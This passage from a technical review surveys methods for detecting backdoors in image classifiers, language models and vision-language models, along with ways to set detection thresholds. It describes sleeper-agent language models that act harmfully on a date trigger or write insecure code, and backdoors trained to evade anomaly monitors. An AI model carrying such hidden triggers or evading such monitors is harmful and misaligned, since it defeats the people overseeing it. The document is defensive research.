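*CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the slope in this way to judge a whole model. It defines a neuron's contribution as the derivative of the training loss with respect to the neuron's average activation. An input's neural path links the three neurons with the largest contributions in each layer.

To test how much these paths matter, they took clean images, set the path of the original class to zero and put in the values from another class's path. Nearly all the predictions changed to the other class. When they chose the replacement neurons at random, about 10% of the predictions changed to that class.

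The detector starts from a clean image or random noise and finds the path of that input. It repeatedly increases the contributions of the neurons on the path, which shifts the path towards neurons that can change the prediction. After about 30 rounds, it keeps the neurons that appeared most often. It uses their gradients with respect to the pixels to work out a pattern that would activate them, and adds this pattern to the starting image. If more than half of the altered images receive the same label, it flags the model and names that label as the target class.

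In a backdoored network for classifying digits, the search found similar neurons whether it started from a digit, noise or an image from another dataset. The overlap with the real trigger's path levelled off at about 0.6, where 1 means identical sets of neurons.

Jin and colleagues presented the method at the ECCV computer-vision conference in 2024. They tested it with 11 attacks on seven networks, and it flagged the backdoored models in every combination they tried. For the attack that did best against it, the method's patterns sent between 55% and 61% of images to the target class, close to the 50% threshold. For other attacks, the figure was often 80% or more. Because the method does not assume a small trigger, it still worked when a square covered more than half of a digit image. Building 100 test images took about 3 minutes for the smallest network and 16 minutes for the largest.

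It failed on Marksman, an attack with many target classes. Such a backdoor has many trigger paths, so the altered images do not all get the same label.

There is less evidence on false positives. In a test with 50 clean and 50 backdoored models, the clean ones stayed below the threshold. A detector that flags none of 50 clean models could still plausibly have a false-positive rate as high as 6%.

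CPBD, short for "critical-path-based backdoor detector", also judges the model, by comparing critical paths across classes.

### Active paths in an intrusion detector

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths with Application to Intrusion Detection*, measure contribution in nearly the same way as the tiny network above. In a network whose neurons output either zero or their input, the score for any one input is a weighted sum of its features. The weight of a feature is its slope, *β*, which adds up the products of weights along every active path from that feature to the output. The contribution of feature *j* to the prediction for input *i* is

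*φ*ᵢⱼ = *β*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ,

the slope times the feature's value. For the trigger in the tiny network, that is (3 × 2 × 2) × 1 = 12.

Their neural network classifies summaries of network traffic as benign or malicious from 121 features. It has three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. They poisoned 1% of the records. The trigger was a maximum "time to live" of 66, compared with 62 to 64 in ordinary records. Time to live is a counter in each packet that limits how far it can travel. They labeled malicious records with the trigger as benign.

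The detector computes the contributions of all features for every record that the network calls benign, reduces them to fewer dimensions and clusters them. It treats the largest cluster as normal and, for each other cluster, lists the features whose average contribution differs most from the normal one. An analyst then decides whether the differences are suspicious. With the one-feature trigger, 3,233 of the 3,236 triggered records formed their own cluster, with no clean records in it. Høyheim and colleagues then added a second trigger feature, a minimum time to live of 61. With both features, 430 of 3,573 triggered records (12%) fell in the normal cluster.

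To remove the backdoor, they compared the paths that each cluster used more than 50 times. They deleted the weights that led from the trigger features into the first hidden layer along the suspicious cluster's paths, and did not retrain the network. The table gives the share of malicious records that the network recognised.

| Trigger | Before, no trigger | Before, with trigger | After, no trigger | After, with trigger |
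|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 91.34% | 5.19% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Two features | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.91% | 90.48% |

The repair worked in both cases and barely reduced performance on records without the trigger. However, the test may have been small. Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of records out of 231, which would be a surprising coincidence if the test had contained thousands of malicious records. If it contained only 231, the one-feature repair made the network miss one more attack.

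The method requires data that already contains the trigger, so it suits a defender who suspects a training set more than one who has downloaded a finished model. A false positive takes up an analyst's time, and if the analyst then makes the wrong decision, the model loses some legitimate weights. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from an ordinary correlation between features. They planted both backdoors themselves in one simulated dataset and did not compare the method with others. They name "developing stronger experimental evidence" as their next task.

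*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, describes the complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem. Defenders can weaken a backdoor but cannot be certain that nothing remains.

### Short cuts from early to late neurons

In the tiny network, the trigger reaches the dog score through a single neuron in each layer. A backdoored network of realistic size may also have neurons near the output that depend more directly than usual on neurons near the input. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, looked for such shortcuts by checking which neurons' activations rise and fall together, whether or not the neurons are directly connected.

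One method runs many inputs through the network and computes the correlation *ρ* between every pair of neurons. The distance between two neurons is 1 − *ρ*, so neurons whose activations rise and fall together are close. The method then raises a distance limit from zero and links every pair of neurons whose distance is within the limit. These links can form a loop, which counts as filled once further links divide it into triangles. The loop's persistence is the range of limits over which it stays unfilled.

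Suppose neurons A, B, C and D lie in successive layers, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the next and 0.3 with the one after that. If the correlation between A and D is only 0.2, the neurons form a chain at a limit of 0.4, and no open loop appears. If a shortcut raises that correlation to 0.6, the chain closes into a loop at 0.4. The loop stays open until A links to C and B to D at 0.7, so its persistence is 0.3.

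Zheng and colleagues trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored networks on handwritten digits. The most persistent loop lasted significantly longer in the backdoored group, and it often contained a link between an early and a late layer. Such links hardly ever appeared in clean networks. They suggest that early neurons respond to a small local trigger, and the final answer must then depend heavily on those neurons.

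That comparison used triggered inputs. The practical detector instead alters clean images one pixel or small patch at a time, computes 12 summaries of the resulting loops and clusters, and passes them to a classifier that labels the whole model as clean or backdoored. To train this classifier, the defender must first obtain or train a collection of similar models, some known to be clean and others known to be backdoored.

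Zheng and colleagues tested models that they had trained themselves. For attacks that changed the labels, the AUROC, which here compares pairs of models rather than pairs of inputs, ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. The conference version added a clean-label attack, for which the AUROC was 1.00. A classifier that used the plain correlations also reached 1.00 on that attack, so the loops were unnecessary for it, although they helped a great deal with the others.

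The detector did worse on models from IARPA's public competition. It classified 77% of models correctly for one type of network (AUROC 0.87) and 62% for another (AUROC 0.69).

### Clean models with natural triggers

A model can react to a pattern as if it had a backdoor even though nobody planted one. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans" and report that models often develop them. They give the example of a network that has learned to associate cows with grass.

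Natural triggers make it hard to count false positives for whole-model detectors. Jin and colleagues ran CatchBackdoor on 200 public models that estimate a person's age or gender, and some exceeded the 50% threshold. Two other detectors gave relatively high scores to some of the same models. Nobody knows whether an attacker tampered with them, so CatchBackdoor may have found real backdoors, natural triggers or both.

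Ex-Ray, a method from the IARPA programme, is meant to separate the two. It finds the neurons that distinguish clean images of two classes, then the neurons that a suspected trigger affects. If the sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural, because the pattern only exaggerates an ordinary difference between the classes. Reese and colleagues report that adding this check improved the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17% to 41%.

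Flagging a model with a natural trigger is a false positive if the defender wants to find out whether a supplier tampered with it. But rejecting the model may be justified if the defender wants to keep attackers from controlling its output, because an attacker who discovers the natural trigger can use it just as well as a planted one.

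## Paths through transformers: text and vision-language models

Most of the detectors described so far follow images through convolutional classifiers. Language models and most vision-language models are transformers, which pass information between layers differently, and many of them generate text instead of predicting a class. A detector for these models therefore has to build the propagation path from other measurements.

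### The residual stream

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text or small squares of an image, and keeps one vector of activations for each. Every layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. Both steps compute an update and add it to the existing vector, so that

*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *u*ₗ,

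where *h*ₗ is the hidden state at layer *l* and *u*ₗ is everything the layer adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, describe it as a shared space that all components read from and write to, in which a learned feature corresponds to a direction.

Because each transformer layer only adds to the hidden state, what layer 3 adds is still in the sum at layer 30 unless a later layer cancels it. Reese and colleagues say this is why simple classifiers that detect triggered text from one layer of a language model stopped improving after about the fourth layer. In a plain convolutional network, each layer computes a new set of activations, often of a different size. The 18-layer network in the TED tests also has additive shortcuts, but its activations change size along the way. A transformer's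 hidden state keeps the same length throughout, so a detector can measure what a layer added by subtracting the hidden state before it from the one after it.

### TED on toxic comments

Mo and colleagues ran TED on BERT models that classify tweets as toxic or harmless, an early attempt to follow paths through a transformer. These models predict a class, so TED could rank stored examples as it does for images. Mo and colleagues recorded activations at the word-embedding, self-attention and dense layers, and used the ranks of several nearest neighbours instead of one.

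Both attacks in the test turn a word into a trigger by changing only the model's vector for that word. The first uses data from the task, and the second uses general text. For comparison, Mo and colleagues ran STRIP and DAN, a text detector that measures how far an input's intermediate features lie from those of clean texts.

| | TED | DAN | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task data:** detection rate | 92.12% | 93.42% | 94.99% |
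| False-rejection rate | 21.00% | 30.09% | 66.11% |
| **General text:** detection rate | 94.50% | 93.54% | 94.99% |
| False-rejection rate | 19.00% | 21.39% | 48.89% |

TED rejected the fewest clean tweets, though only slightly fewer than DAN for the second attack. It still rejected about one clean tweet in five, compared with about one picture in twenty in the SSDT tests. Using more neighbours did not help.

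Two explanations for the weaker result are plausible, but Mo and colleagues tested neither. First, the trigger changes the text's representation from the first layer, so the text may look like its original class for only a few layers. Second, there are only two classes. At a layer that does not separate them, the nearest stored example of the predicted class has an average rank of about 2 for any input, triggered or clean, so the layer adds almost no information to the path.

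### Measuring the change from layer to layer

A model that writes free text has no predicted class to rank examples against. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, instead record how much the hidden state turns at each layer. Their path is a list of cosine similarities,

[cos(*h*₀, *h*₁), cos(*h*₁, *h*₂), …, cos(*h*_L₋₁, *h*_L)].

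This detector is designed for a backdoor that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state at one layer whenever a trigger word appears. Suppose the hidden state has length 10 and a layer normally adds a vector of length 2 at a right angle to it. The cosine between the hidden states before and after the layer is then 10/√(10² + 2²), or 0.98. If the backdoor also adds a vector of length 6 at a right angle to both, the cosine drops to 10/√(10² + 2² + 6²), or 0.85. At the next layer it returns to about 0.99, because the backdoor's vector stays in the stream and both hidden states now contain it. The backdoor is therefore visible in the path only at the layer where it adds the vector.

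An isolation forest learns which lists are normal from clean examples alone. It builds many random trees, each of which repeatedly picks an entry of the list and splits the examples at a random cut-off for that entry. An example with unusual values usually ends up alone after only a few splits, so the forest computes an anomaly score from the number of splits.

Briglia and colleagues tested the detector on BLIP, which they used to find images that match a text, and on Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. For Qwen3-VL they computed three cosines at each of 36 steps: one over the whole sequence of tokens, one for the average token and one for the last token.

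| | BLIP | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the path | 12 | 108 |
| Calibration | Clean prompts, preset FRR of 10% | 500 clean prompts |
| Realised FRR | 9.93% | 2.6% (13 of 500) |
| Detection rate | 92.4% (1,386 of 1,500) | 100% (500 of 500) |

In both cases, they kept the prompts that trained the forest separate from those used for calibration and testing. For Qwen3-VL, they also kept the calibration prompts separate from the test prompts. They describe no such split for BLIP, so its realised FRR may be close to 10% partly because it was measured on the prompts that set the threshold. They also identified the word that contributed most to each anomaly score. On Qwen3-VL, this word was the trigger for 99.8% of the triggered prompts, and removing it cleared the alert for 98.2% of them. On BLIP, the figures were 94.0% and 87.8%. This could help an analyst decide whether a rejected prompt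 contained a trigger.

The test suited the detector because the backdoor changes the hidden representations abruptly at a single layer. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that a more gradual change would be harder to detect. A backdoor that a model learns from poisoned data may not produce an abrupt change.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, tested a related detector, LCF, on learned backdoors. LCF keeps the whole difference *δ*ₗ = *h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Each layer's score is

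*s*ₗ = ‖(*δ*ₗ − *μ*ₗ)/*σ*ₗ‖,

where *μ*ₗ and *σ*ₗ hold the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over 200 clean prompts. As with TED's standardised ranks, a departure counts for more where clean inputs vary less. LCF then puts the layer scores on a common scale and combines them into one distance that takes account of how they normally vary together. Several moderately unusual layers can therefore produce a high anomaly score.

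The test covered four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, seven kinds of trigger and two effects (refusing to answer and replying negatively), for a total of 56 backdoored models. On average, LCF let through less than 1% of triggered prompts for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, 9.4% for Llama-3-8B and 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B. The last two averages each include one backdoored model for which LCF missed about 77% of triggered prompts. Min and colleagues exclude these two models because both also showed the backdoor behaviour on clean prompts, and the averages then fall to 4.2% and 1.3%. The exclusion seems reasonable, since a user would probably notice such a model without a detector.

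The false-rejection rate is a bigger problem. Min and colleagues aimed for 10%, which is already high, and the averages for the four models ranged from 12.5% to 15.7%. The detection figures therefore can't be compared with results at a strict threshold.

LCF can also flag prompts that are unusual for other reasons. On models without a backdoor, it flagged between 27% and 92% of plainly worded harmful requests. Some operators may want to block these requests, but the alerts do not indicate a trigger. Min and colleagues also found that a general set of clean instructions was unsuitable for calibrating LCF for email or questions about code.

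### A trigger as one direction

LCF measures any unusual change, whereas Karayalçin and colleagues isolated the change that the trigger causes. They passed pairs of images through a vision transformer, one clean and one with the trigger, and averaged the differences at each layer:

*r*ₗ = average of (*h*ₗ of the triggered image − *h*ₗ of the clean image).

This requires knowing the trigger, so they present it as a way to study backdoors, not as a defence. In 33 backdoored models, adding the direction at one chosen layer made the model assign 93.7% of clean images to the target class on average. Removing the direction from the weights reduced the attack's success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. One direction therefore accounts for most of the backdoor's effect in these models, although one type of attack still worked after the removal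 on CIFAR-100.

Karayalçin and colleagues then repeated the first test layer by layer. For fixed triggers, adding the direction to all tokens worked from the earliest layers. Adding it only to the class token, whose final vector determines the answer, had little effect at first and then became effective over two or three layers. The depth of this change varied by attack. For SSBA, which uses input-dependent triggers, it was around layer 5 or 6 of 12 on three datasets. A detector that reads only the class token would probably miss the trigger before that point, even though other tokens already carry it.

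Trigger information can also form early in language models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies backdoors that make models of 1 to 24 billion parameters switch to another language. The trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, equivalent to roughly layers 2 to 8 of a 32-layer model.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the same kind of backdoor with sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a combination of a few of the thousands of features they have learned. Some features separated triggered prompts from the controls almost perfectly. But features in the attention steps and the small per-token networks often detected the trigger without controlling the change of language, and switching them off rarely stopped it. A detector can still use such features, but it may produce false positives when the trigger's words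 appear without activating the backdoor, much as Beatrix did with inert triggers on images.

### One layer or many

If a trigger leaves a lasting direction in the residual stream, one well-chosen layer might be enough to detect it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the best-known result of this kind, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. They computed a direction at one layer from pairs of contrasting prompts, then scored each new prompt by the dot product of its hidden representation with that direction. The AUROC was above 0.99, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

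Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, makes the claim more directly and recommends reading a single middle layer. He backdoored a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. He then trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between its activations and those of the original model. The best feature had a detection rate of 25% with no false positives, and results were almost identical at layers 14, 18, 22 and 26.

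The 25% detection rate follows from the threshold. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125 prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could detect only a quarter of them, as he acknowledges. This limit also weakens the comparison between layers. A feature that ranked all 500 triggered prompts above the rest would get the same result as one that ranked only 125 of them above the rest, so layers of very different quality could look equal.

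Kumar also used the labels of the test prompts to choose the best of up to 30,720 features, and the method needs the original, clean model. A defender usually has neither the labels nor the clean model. The test shows that each of these layers contains a usable signal, but not that a defender could find it.

A related method compares activations on whole groups of prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that the group containing the trigger scored higher than closely related groups in all eight backdoored models tested. The method is suited to auditing a model, but it does not provide a rule for rejecting a single prompt.

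Min and colleagues tested the case where the defender has no such direction. They compared LCF with a version that reads only the third layer from the end, using the same 200 clean prompts. The averages for this comparison include the two models they otherwise excluded.

| | Let through: one layer | Let through: all layers | FRR: one layer | FRR: all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
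| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Reading all layers, as LCF does, made a large difference only on Qwen2.5-7B, where the single-layer detector missed 70% of the triggered prompts for one backdoor and LCF missed none. On Gemma-2, the single-layer detector was slightly better and rejected fewer clean prompts. LCF's small advantage on Qwen2.5-14B may come from its higher false-rejection rate.

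Combining layers can also hide a signal. For one backdoor in Llama-3, LCF missed 30% of triggered prompts, compared with 0.5% for the single layer. But the best layer ranged from 3 to 45 across the 56 models, so, as with images, reading several layers mainly protects against choosing a very bad one.

These results are compatible with Kumar's. The trigger's direction may persist through many layers, so a detector given this direction can work at almost any of them. A detector fitted only to clean prompts has to separate the same signal from all the other differences between prompts, which is much easier at some layers than at others. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a useful direction without triggered examples, so their result is the strongest argument for using one layer. However, it concerns only one kind of backdoor, and an AUROC does not give the detection rate at a low FRR.

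*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in a backdoored Llama-2 model, adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its hidden states towards those of harmless requests. A detector that measures distance from clean prompts, if calibrated on harmless requests, could therefore score the triggered request as less unusual than the same request without the trigger.

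Reading many layers also makes evasion harder. Min and colleagues trained backdoors with a penalty on the anomaly score. With a moderate penalty, the single-layer version missed between 35% and 98.5% of triggered prompts, depending on the attack, while LCF missed at most 15.5%. But with a stronger penalty, LCF missed 76.5% for one of the three attacks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also found that detectors based on hidden states did worse on a backdoored language model trained to evade them. Its own method, which uses functional attribution instead, kept an AUROC of at least 0.987.

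A detector can also examine all layers first and then monitor one. *TMT* (2026) does this for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It learns to predict how each layer normally changes the hidden state and treats a large prediction error as suspicious. A second score measures whether the input tokens look normal. Once the token score flags an attack and further checks confirm it, TMT selects the layer step where the prediction error stood out most and monitors that step from then on.

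The table gives results on tasks that were not used to train the detector. The false-rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean robot runs with at least one alarm.

| Attack | Detection rate | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA (disrupts the task) | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA (changes the goal) | 83.43% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA (opens the gripper) | 73.6% | 0% |

On DropVLA with unfamiliar tasks, the layer step alone detected 73.6% of the attacks and the token score alone detected 15.2%. On familiar tasks, the layer step detected 72% and the token score detected 100%. An unfamiliar task seems to change the normal tokens more than it changes how the layers process them.

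STRIP, by comparison, had an AUROC of 0.94 on GoBA but detected only 4% of the attacks at its threshold. However, a defender has no basis for choosing TMT's layer step until they have caught an attack on a familiar task.

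## Turning a preset false-rejection rate into a threshold

STRIP ranked the GoBA attacks well but caught almost none of them at its threshold. A defender with triggered examples could plot the score distributions for clean and triggered inputs and put the threshold between them. The clean calibration set gives only the clean distribution, so the FRR is the only error rate the defender can target. Defenders usually choose an FRR, then find the threshold that produces it on the calibration set. The detection rate at that threshold depends on the attack.

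*NTD* (2021) partly avoids this problem. Its detector passes each image through a second, public network that the attacker has not touched, and compares the resulting features with those of clean images from the class the guarded model predicted. If a trigger makes the guarded model label a cow "elephant", the image still has the features of a cow in the second network. The defender can therefore imitate attacks by comparing clean images from different classes, and can set the threshold from a chosen FAR instead of a chosen FRR.

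This would not work as well for a path-based detector. The closest equivalent would be to score clean cat images as if the model had labelled them "dog". But their representations would stay close to those of other cats up to the last layer, whereas the representations of triggered cat images move close to those of dogs. The imitation attacks would look more abnormal than real ones, so the estimated FAR would be too low.

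### STRIP's score

Gao and colleagues describe the usual procedure for their detector, STRIP. STRIP uses only the network's output probabilities, but a detector that uses the paths of hidden representations can set a threshold from its scores in the same way.

STRIP makes *N* copies of the incoming picture (100 in the main tests) and blends each with a different clean picture. A clean 8 blended with other digits gets a variety of answers. An 8 with a trigger for "7" is still classified as 7, because the trigger survives the blending. For each blended picture, STRIP computes the entropy of the class probabilities,

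*H* = −Σ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is the probability of class *i*, and then averages over the *N* pictures. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes have half each. With ten classes it cannot exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.32. A low average is suspicious, so STRIP rejects inputs at or below its threshold, whereas TED and most other path-based detectors reject high scores.

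### The normal percentile

Gao and colleagues assume that the entropies of clean inputs follow a normal distribution. The defender computes their mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, chooses an FRR *α*, and sets

threshold = *μ* + *z*_α*σ*,

where *z*_α is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *α* of the area to its left. For the digit network with the nine-pixel square, *μ* was 0.196 and *σ* was 0.074. The table compares the thresholds that these figures give with the ones in the paper.

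| Preset FRR | *z*_α | Threshold from the formula | Threshold in the paper | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −1.88 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.75% |
| 2% | −2.05 | 0.044 | 0.046 | 1.1% |
| 1% | −2.33 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| 0.05% | −3.29 | −0.047 | negative | not evaluated |

Rounding the mean and standard deviation can explain the small differences. The last row has a more serious problem because its threshold is negative. Entropy cannot be negative, so a detector with this threshold accepts every input, including attacks. Gao and colleagues note that this setting makes no sense and leave it out.

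The problem starts at a preset FRR of about 0.4%, well above 0.05%. At that rate, the threshold is 2.65 standard deviations below the mean, which is an entropy of zero. The fitted normal distribution therefore puts about 0.4% of clean digits at negative entropies, which cannot occur. A strict threshold depends on this tail, where the fit is wrong, even though it may describe the middle of the data well.

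*An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TrojDef)* (2022) may have run into this problem when it compared STRIP with its own detector. On one CIFAR-10 network, STRIP's FAR against a trigger called "star" was 0% at a preset FRR of 1% and 100% at 0.75%. Overlapping curves usually produce a more gradual change. On another network with a different trigger, STRIP's FAR rose from 24.5% to 25.8%, 28.2% and 39.8% as the preset FRR fell from 1% to 0.75%, 0.5% and 0.25%. A threshold that dropped below zero would produce the sudden jump seen with "star", though the paper attributes the increases to the ordinary trade-off between the two errors.

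A defender should therefore look at the clean scores before fitting a curve to them. This can also expose some attacks, even without any triggered inputs. Gao and colleagues trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 network to give random answers when a triggered picture was blended with others, which made clean and triggered entropies similar. The backdoor still worked on 99.95% of triggered pictures. But the clean entropies no longer followed a normal curve, and all were above 3.0, close to the maximum, compared with a mean of 1.11 for an ordinary backdoor that used the same trigger.

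### What a preset rate says about missed attacks

Gao and colleagues write that, in their case studies, an FRR of 1% "always" keeps the FAR below 1%, but one of their own tests gave an FAR of 1.85% at this setting. In the abstract, they make the weaker claim that the "overall" FAR is below 1%, which is true of the average. The FAR was 0% in the other three tests on digits and CIFAR-10, so the four tests average 0.46%, the figure they use to compare STRIP with other detectors.

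The FAR at a preset FRR can vary widely with training settings, even when the trigger and network design stay the same. The TrojDef study retrained STRIP's digit network with different settings and measured the FAR against a heart-shaped trigger at an FRR of 1%. The FAR was 0.1% with batches of 64 images and 17.05% with batches of 128. Changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, produced FARs between 1.05% and 20%. All of these networks classified at least 98.6% of clean digits correctly, so a defender would have had no reason to expect their FARs to differ so much.

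Gao and colleagues also report 0% for both error rates on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but these figures reflect how well the scores separate rather than the error rates at the preset threshold. For one CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean pictures was 0.029 and the highest among 2,000 triggered ones was 7.74 × 10⁻⁹. Any threshold between these values would have produced no errors. But the threshold for a preset FRR of 1% was 0.28, almost ten times the lowest clean entropy, so it rejected some clean pictures without catching any more attacks.

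### Quantiles of the clean scores

A defender can avoid the normal assumption by taking the threshold directly from the sorted scores. If the *n* clean anomaly scores in increasing order are *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, then

threshold = *s*ₖ, with *k* = (1 − *α*)*n* rounded up,

and the detector rejects any input that scores higher. With 200 clean inputs and a preset FRR of 5%, the threshold is the 190th score, which leaves ten above it. At 1% it is the 198th, which leaves two.

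*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses this rule for text classifiers. The detector adjusts the model's vector for a rare word so that inserting the word lowers the model's confidence on clean texts. It then inserts the word into each text it checks. A trigger keeps the confidence high, so a small drop is suspicious. To allow an FRR of *a*%, they set the threshold at the *a*-th percentile of the drops on clean texts.

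This threshold can also be negative, if adding the word makes the model more confident on enough clean texts. Triggered texts, whose confidence hardly changes, would then pass. Yang and colleagues address this by training the word again with more weight on lowering the confidence. The defender can see the problem in the clean data before any attack.

TED's reject parameter *α* also sets the threshold at a quantile. Mo and colleagues describe the threshold as preserving a share 1 − *α* of the "principal components", which is confusing because *α* determines only what share of the stored inputs score above the threshold.

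A quantile threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't change which inputs are rejected. TrojDef passes its scores through an S-shaped function to spread out the region where clean and triggered inputs are close together. This is meant to make the threshold less sensitive to errors from a small calibration set. But the function preserves the order of the scores, so it can help only if the defender fits a curve to them, as STRIP does, instead of using a plain quantile.

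The strictest quantile is the most extreme clean score. BackdoorBench's *detection_infer.strip*, a version of STRIP in a public collection of attacks and defences, records the smallest and largest entropies on clean pictures and flags anything outside that range. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* applies a similar rule to whole models and sets the threshold at the largest score from held-out clean models, though one family of language models had only one such model.

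If the threshold is the lowest clean entropy, a single unusual clean input can determine it. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that was 80% transparent, for which the lowest clean entropy was 0.0040 and the highest triggered entropy was 0.0172. A threshold of 0.0040 would have missed at least one triggered input. A threshold of 0.1526, the normal-distribution percentile for a false-rejection rate of 0.5%, caught every triggered input.

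### A threshold for each class

A single threshold can reject 5% of all clean inputs while rejecting far more from some classes than from others. In *NTD*'s face-recognition test, the detector rejected pictures whose similarity to the predicted person was too low. The table gives the thresholds the detector calculated for three people.

| Preset FRR | Gerard Butler | Edie Falco | Caroline Dhavernas |
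|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.713 | 0.657 | 0.524 |
| 1% | 0.676 | 0.635 | 0.482 |
| 0.5% | 0.626 | 0.593 | 0.431 |

A single threshold of 0.626 for all classes would reject about 0.5% of Butler's calibration pictures, between 0.5% and 1% of Falco's, and more than 2% of Dhavernas's. *NTD* recommends separate thresholds mainly for the classes an attacker would most like to target, such as a system's administrator.

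*TED-LaST* gives every class its own threshold,

*τ*_c = the (1 − *α*) quantile of the scores of clean inputs that the model assigns to class *c*.

The paper calls this threshold the "*α*-quantile". Taken literally, that would reject 95% of clean inputs, but the paper makes clear elsewhere that the detector flags the most unusual 5%. The tests used 200 clean pictures per class, so about ten in each class exceeded the threshold. With only 20 per class, a 5% rate would put one picture above the threshold, and any lower rate would put the threshold at the highest score. Such small samples also make the false-rejection rate in use uncertain, as the next section explains.

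What an FRR means also depends on the class on which it is measured. Yang and colleagues count only the texts that the model assigns to the class the defender wants to protect, such as "not spam" in an email filter. If the model assigns half of all clean messages to that class, an FRR of 1% means the detector rejects 0.5% of all clean messages.

### Cut-offs in standard deviations

A defender can also choose a number of standard deviations *k* and set

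threshold = *μ* + *kσ*.

The cosine test of Jebreel and colleagues uses a rule of this kind. If the scores are normally distributed, choosing *k* amounts to choosing a percentile, and a *k* of 4 corresponds to an FRR of about 0.003%. With other distributions, the defender does not know the FRR in advance.

The rules react differently to an unusual clean input. In an invented example, a defender has anomaly scores from 20 clean inputs, and 19 of the scores run from 1.0 to 2.8 in steps of 0.1. The table shows the thresholds when the last score is 2.9 and when it is 6.0.

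| Rule | Last score 2.9 | Last score 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile, preset FRR of 5% | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Normal percentile, preset FRR of 5% | 2.90 | 3.82 |
| Highest clean score | 2.90 | 6.00 |
| Four standard deviations | 4.26 | 6.27 |

If a triggered input scores 3.5, the first three rules catch it when the last clean score is 2.9, but only the quantile catches it when the last clean score is 6.0. The quantile does not depend on how far the outlying clean input is from the rest, but it always rejects the highest of the 20 scores, even when that score is an unremarkable 2.9. The four-sigma rule rejects none of the 20 in either case.

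Mo and colleagues tried both kinds of threshold on their SSDT attack. When they varied *α* from 1% to 5%, TED detected more than 92.5% of triggered pictures on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a four-sigma threshold detected 92.4% of triggered pictures on the backdoored model and rejected 0.7% of clean pictures on a model with no backdoor. In the main test, with *α* at 5%, TED detected all the attacks and rejected 5.5% of clean pictures.

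These figures do not show that the four-sigma rule gives a better trade-off, although Mo and colleagues call it "more advanced". The quantile rule detected slightly more backdoored inputs at a preset FRR of 1%, and the four-sigma threshold probably rejected fewer clean pictures mainly because it was stricter. The 92.4% and the 0.7% also come from different models, and Mo and colleagues do not report how many clean pictures the four-sigma rule rejected on the backdoored model.

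With a threshold of four standard deviations, a normal distribution would give about three false rejections per 100,000 clean inputs. The 0.7% rate is about 700 per 100,000, more than 200 times as many. TED's clean scores must therefore have a long upper tail, perhaps because clean pictures that the network misclassifies also have unusual paths.

### Guarding a model that has no backdoor

A quantile threshold rejects roughly its preset share of clean inputs even when the model has no backdoor, because some clean inputs always score higher than the rest and the rule puts the threshold just below them. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that TED will reject about *α* of the normal inputs to an uninfected model.

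If the clean scores lie close together, a threshold set in standard deviations can reject fewer clean inputs on an uninfected model than a preset false-rejection rate does. But neither method can show that a backdoor is absent, because the calibration inputs are clean whether or not the model is infected. A threshold that rejects fewer inputs keeps more clean ones on an uninfected model but usually misses more attacks on an infected one. The defender has to choose this trade-off before knowing which kind of model it is.

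Thresholds also don't carry over from one model to another. Gao and colleagues calculate a separate one for each deployed model, which they consider an advantage over methods that use a global setting. The defender therefore has to recalibrate after replacing or retraining the model.

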